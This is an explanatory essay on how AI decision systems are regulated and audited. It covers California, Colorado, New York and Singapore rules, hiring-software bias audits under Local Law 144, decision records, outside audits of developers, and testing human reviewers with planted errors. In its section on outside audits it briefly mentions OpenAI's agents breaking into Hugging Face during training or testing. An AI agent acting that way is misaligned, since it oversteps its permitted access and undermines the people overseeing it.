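California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. The technology is covered only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business can show that a person was really involved only if that person:

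- knows how to interpret the output;
- reviews it along with other relevant information;
- has the authority to change the decision.

This comes close to a legal definition of usable authority. The rules don't apply to a bank whose reviewers meet it. A bank whose reviewers simply click "approve" must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it was used, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the result. These duties give a bank a reason to make its review genuine or admit that it isn't, but also a reason to describe 63-second reviews as genuine. The effect of the rules therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator looks at how reviewers actually work. The rules don't cover government agencies, so they would not help Ana.

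Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further by requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system. Deployers had to carry out impact assessments, give people reasons for adverse decisions, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The right to correct data might have helped someone in Ana's position most.

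In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite. The 2024 text therefore shows how legislators first divided the duties, but it is a less reliable guide to what a business in Colorado must do now.

The main duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From January 2027, they must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. That is unlikely to worry a developer of that size, though being caught making a false statement about safety might worry it.

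Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, to decide which people are accountable for it, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking that this approval remains effective. Much of this advice would be useful to the retailer whose agent nearly refunded the coffee machine twice.

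| Instrument | Who has duties | Main stages | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Design, before first use, and in use | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most duties |
| California's rules | Businesses using the technology | Before use, and after a decision | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Developers and deployers | Design, before use, and after a decision | Up to $20,000 per violation |
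| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Development, release and after incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents | Before and during use | None |

California's individual fines are much smaller than Europe's, but they can add up. If a bank failed to notify 10,000 applicants and the regulator counted each failure as a separate violation, the total could reach about $27 million.

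### Whether these laws work

There is very little evidence that any of these instruments prevents harm. The EU's high-risk duties cannot produce an enforcement record before December 2027, and the main duties in California and New York begin only in January 2027. Evidence about the conditions for good review is more encouraging, since Allegheny County's screeners had most of them and corrected many faulty scores. But the county created those conditions without the AI Act. A company that acts only because a law requires it may certify that its reviewers are trained without giving them enough time to review decisions.

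Regulators will soon be able to count the assessments that deployers send them. A high count would show that organisations had filled in the template, and perhaps that some had found a problem by doing so. To learn whether oversight had improved, a regulator would need to compare how many errors reviewers caught before and after the duties applied.

The EU's exemption for older designs could help with this. From December 2027, some banks will be using systems that must meet the new requirements while others use similar systems that are exempt. Simply comparing the two groups could mislead, because suppliers that hurry to sell before the deadline may have worse products. If both groups planted known errors among their cases in 2027 and again a year after the deadline, researchers could compare how much each group had improved at catching them. The banks would have to run the first test before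 the law requires anything of them.

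## What audits can find at each stage

An audit is a systematic, independent effort to gather and evaluate evidence about an organisation or a system and report the result. Most audits of automated decisions examine the software or the company that built it. Less commonly, an audit examines the people who review the decisions, as when a bank plants known errors among its files. The source of the evidence strongly affects what the auditor can find.

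### Companies, models, uses and decisions

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing the developer's governance, the model itself and the products that other companies build with it. In a governance audit, outsiders examine who is responsible for what inside the developer, how it manages risk and whether its documents record why it made each design choice. They need access to premises, papers, staff and training data. Model auditors test what a model can do before anyone adapts it to a particular use. They need the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has, but not access to the rest of the company. Product auditors check whether a product's purpose is legal and how it affects different groups of people, and they often need only its inputs and outputs.

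These audits examine procedures and patterns, so Ana's case could go unnoticed in all of them. An audit of individual decisions would sample cases and establish what the system received, what it produced, what the reviewer did and whether the outcome was right.

| Subject of the audit | Evidence | Who holds it | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies, risk assessments, minutes, interviews | The developer, and the deployer for its own staffing and targets | A faulty model that came out of a careful process |
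| Model | The model, its training data, test results | The developer | Harm that depends on the threshold, the caseload or local rules |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, results for different groups | Mostly the deployer | The reason one person was refused |
| Individual decisions | Case files, logs, the reviewer's actions, facts from outside the file | The deployer, the supplier and the person affected | A bad objective that the system applied consistently |

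Facts from outside the file matter most for someone like Ana, because an auditor who only reread her file would see the same doubled income that the caseworker saw. If one flag in twenty wrongly stops a payment, a random sample of 50 flags has a 92 percent chance of including at least one such case. Phoning the employer in all 50 cases would take an auditor about eight hours at ten minutes a call.

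Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to the many companies that build on a model, and decided this would be too hard. That may be right for language models. But the agency made the choice that left Ana's caseworker 20 minutes for each flag, and an auditor who visited only the supplier would not learn about it.

Public bodies can be easier to audit because many already have an auditor. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed how New York City governs its use of AI and made recommendations in 2023. City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried them out. It had set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of AI tools, but some assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used. A governance audit can establish that such a list depends on self-reporting, but auditors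 have to inspect the agencies to find out what is missing from it.

### A tool that passes and a process that fails

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Software recommends some applicants, and recruiters choose from those.

American agencies often judge a selection process by the four-fifths rule, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb and does not prove discrimination.

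| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| The tool recommends | 400 (40%) | 360 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Recruiters accept, of those recommended | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Selected, of all applicants | 200 (20%) | 144 (14.4%) | 0.72 |

An auditor who examined only the tool would report 0.90, a comfortable pass. The recruiters would pass as well, though barely, because 0.80 is not below four-fifths. Yet the whole process fails, because the ratios multiply:

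$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

With three stages at 0.80 each, the overall ratio would be about 0.51, and every stage would still have passed.

The employer can also use the breakdown to see whether the tool or the recruiters contributed more to the gap. If the tool had recommended 40 percent of both groups and the recruiters had behaved as before, they would have selected 160 people from group B, for a ratio of 0.80. If the tool had stayed the same and the recruiters had accepted half of the recommended applicants from both groups, they would have selected 180, for a ratio of 0.90. The recruiters therefore contributed more. They might have had good reasons, such as information from interviews that the software lacked, but the ratios can't show whether they did. An employer that had audited only its software would not have known to examine the recruiters' decisions.

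Auditing only the final result has the opposite problem. If a tool has a ratio of 0.70 and recruiters favour group B by 1.2 to 1, the overall ratio is 0.84. The process passes, but recruiters never saw the good applicants from group B whom the tool screened out.

The law has not settled which of these ratios to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a "bias audit" of certain hiring software, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) recommend auditing the whole system as the employer uses it. They acknowledge that this is hard because one vendor may read the CVs, another may rank them and the employer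 may set the cut-off, while a site such as LinkedIn holds applicant data that it has no duty to share. They argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system.

### Complete logs and a badly chosen target

Better records of each decision would help in the hiring example, because an auditor could follow every applicant through both stages. But the records might not show that the software was selecting for the wrong thing.

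Suppose the employer wants good sales staff, but its supplier trains the tool to predict who will stay for two years, because payroll data record that reliably. An applicant who has an excellent sales history but has changed jobs often scores 41, below the threshold of 60. The log contains her CV, the model version, the threshold and the recruiter's confirmation, and an auditor who reruns the case gets 41 again. The log is accurate, and the prediction that she is unlikely to stay for two years may also be right.

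To find the fault, the auditor must compare the scores with a measure of what the employer actually wanted, such as sales per person. Researchers made the same kind of comparison for the health algorithm that predicted cost. The employer would also have to hire some low scorers to learn whether they sell well.

A governance auditor might reach the same finding faster by asking who chose the target, what else they considered and whether anyone from the sales department was present. The auditor needs no statistics for this, but does need someone who remembers the discussion or minutes that record it.

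### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City's law is the best test so far of mandatory audits for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to get it independently audited every year for differences by race and sex, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool even if the audit finds large differences.

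*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early search for audit results. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. These searches and a follow-up survey of the employers yielded 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

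Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but this is a poor guide to hiring software in general because employers have reason not to publish low ratios. An employer that publishes one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Not publishing for a year would cost it at most $547,500 for a single violation, and only if the city acted. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

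Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

They also found that many of the figures were less informative than they seemed. Employers may pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Because employers set different cut-offs, the pooled ratio may not describe any single employer's results. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator, so its results don't measure how the tool treats real people.

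The most common problem was applicants whose race or sex nobody had recorded, which affected 83 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let *s* be the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number of known applicants from that group and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

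$$\frac{s}{n + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

In the hiring example, the tool recommends 360 of 1,000 known applicants from group B. Suppose another 200 applicants, whose group is unknown, all belong to group B. If the tool recommended them all, the ratio rises to about 1.17. If it rejected them all, the rate falls to 360 out of 1,200, or 30 percent, and the ratio to 0.75, so the tool's comfortable pass might be a failure. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they made the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same way as the known ones, 28 percent could have been.

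An alert regulator might have caught some of this. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025 and called its work ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

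The department also relied on complaints, but most of them may never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75 percent never got there. Even a working hotline would help little, because applicants can't complain about a tool that the employer hasn't mentioned.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget and more staff, and that its new commissioner has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. Even with more staff, the department will still struggle to find out which employers the law covers.

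### When employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Coverage therefore depends on how managers use the software, so two companies with identical software can have different duties, and each employer judges its own use. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers whose managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law does not cover them.

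In the hiring example, the software removed 600 applicants from group A and 640 from group B before any recruiter looked, so it alone decided the outcome for those 1,240 people. On a fair reading of the rules, the tool is covered. The employer could argue that the recruiters plainly make the decision, because they turn down at least half of the people the software recommends. It can decide that the tool isn't covered without telling anyone or giving a reason.

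Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up survey in *Null Compliance*, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. The paper's title refers to the resulting problem that a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law. The employer may not use software covered by the law, have never heard of the law, have exempted itself or be hiding a bad result. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law, and the city is in much the same position unless it investigates.

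This kind of discretion also gives employers an incentive to conduct the token review that Green warned about, because they can avoid the audit that might have shown how little their recruiters change the automated decisions.

A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to file a list of its hiring software with the city and give its reasons for treating any of it as exempt. This would cost little, and a false statement would itself be a violation that an inspector could prove. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the regulator, which would keep a public archive. At present, a company can replace last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and the old figures disappear.

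### Explaining a decision without the evidence

An employer that complies fully may still be unable to explain a particular rejection. Suppose an applicant scores 58 in April, when the threshold is 60. The employer lowers the threshold to 55 in June, and the supplier replaces the model in July. When the applicant asks for an explanation in September, the employer's log contains only her CV and the word "rejected". The employer runs her CV through the new model and gets 63. It would be guessing if it told her that she had too little experience, because the new score doesn't show why the old model scored her below the threshold.

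According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies typically connect their own systems to a model that somebody else runs. Their logs often record inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model produced the result, what instructions it received or how other software processed the output afterwards.

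Local Law 144 places the duties on the employer alone. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, and that employers often receive only a high-level summary of how a tool works. The European ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores helps by making the producer of an influential score responsible for explaining it. But a supplier that can explain a score of 58 may not know that the employer's threshold was 60.

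A record that could answer a challenge would contain the technical details that Piernot finds missing, along with an account of what the reviewer saw and did:

- the data as the system received them, with the source and date of each item;
- the version of the model and of any other software that affected the result;
- the instructions given to the model, and any documents it retrieved;
- the settings and thresholds in force at the time;
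- the original output, and anything that later changed it;
- what appeared on the reviewer's screen, how long the file was open and what the reviewer did;
- who could have changed the result, and under which rule or approval;
- when the decision took effect, and what happened on appeal.

Ana's tribunal could have used the first item to see that both wage entries came from the same employer's payroll feed. The sixth item would have shown whether the caseworker could see those entries.

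Software should collect nearly all of this automatically. If the bank's reviewers had to spend 30 seconds of each case filling in a form, they would lose almost half of their 63 seconds. The deployer's contract must also require the supplier to record versions and keep old ones available for as long as people can bring a challenge. Such a detailed record holds a lot of personal information about staff as well as applicants. Reviewers who know that a manager can see how long they spend on each file may leave files open while they do something else.

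### Outside audits of developers

Even a deployer with perfect records would know little about how its supplier trained the model. During 2026, legislators, the White House and several AI laboratories considered sending outsiders into the companies that develop the models.

How much such an audit achieves depends partly on who appoints the auditor. Mökander and colleagues describe several options. The developer can choose and pay a private firm, as companies do for their accounts. A government agency can do the work, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. An industry body could collect fees from its members, or a non-profit could rely on grants. A firm that the developer pays has a reason not to upset its client. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring software marked tools as having "passed" various standards even where demographic data were missing for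 most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it recorded a failure. A public agency has less reason to be lenient but may lack the expertise, as the city's review of those 32 companies showed.

In September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that relies on the companies to police themselves. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These mainly concern governance, so they could affect a model long before its release. However, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If an auditor reports that a company's controls are poor, it is up to the company's own board to act. Mökander and colleagues say this is normal for governance audits and that the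 reports usually stay private.

Embedded evaluators could reach further into training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice a problem while a model is still in training or testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company can usually choose whom to invite and when to end the arrangement, unless it gives up those powers. Evaluators who depend on their hosts for access, and see them every day, may also become reluctant to criticise them. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to be independent and to work closely with developers, but accept that people may reasonably doubt whether one person can do both.

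What happens after a bad finding matters even more. If an outside evaluator lacks the veto that OpenAI proposed for its own senior managers, and cannot even publish its findings, it could watch a dangerous run continue. In Bovens's terms, the evaluator would have information and perhaps debate, but no way to bring about consequences.

Unlike a pledge, a statute can take the choice of auditor away from the developer and penalize a bad result. Two state bills, SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California, address outside audits. As introduced in 2025, the California bill required auditors to enrol with a state agency that would also receive reports of misconduct. This might discourage auditors from passing every client, but enrolment alone does not oblige developers to hire an auditor.

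New York City's experience suggests that a law on developers should also let outsiders check whether it applies. A revenue threshold like the one in New York's RAISE Act is much easier to check than a manager's claim about how much weight he gives to a score. The law should also say what happens when a developer fails its audit. Otherwise, a developer with a bad result has the same reason to keep quiet as an employer with a low ratio.

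### Auditing the reviewers

None of these audits of developers would show whether a reviewer at Ana's agency can stop a mistake. Shariff proposes a score, not yet tested, for the gap between documented and actual authority. To calculate it, he would compare an organisation's written rules with its decision logs, map who influences whom and interview staff. He would separately audit who controls an AI agent's objective and permissions. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result before anyone used it, because each group can spot errors that the others would miss.

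The comparison with logs seems the most useful part and the easiest to start. If the rules allow caseworkers to clear flags and three of the five have never cleared one, an auditor has a reason to ask them why. A supervisor may have pressured them not to, or all their flags may have been correct. The auditor can plant known errors to help determine which explanation is right.

The number of planted errors matters. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the margin of error on that share is roughly

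$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If reviewers catch ten of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 28 to 72 percent, a range too wide to act on. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 percent. The bank could plant ten errors a day for ten working days, and only one in 200 of the files its reviewers see would contain one. Each of the five reviewers would see about 20 of these files, so the test would measure the review arrangement as a whole reasonably well but would not rank individual reviewers fairly.

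The auditor, rather than the manager whose department is under review, should choose the errors to plant in the test files, preferably from past mistakes that reached customers. Obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are, while errors that the screen gives them no means of detecting would make them look careless. The auditor can plant some files with duplicate wages and show the separate payroll entries in only half of them. The difference between the two catch rates measures how much leaving those entries off the screen reduces detection. The auditor must also count how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, and someone has to remove the planted files before they affect anyone.
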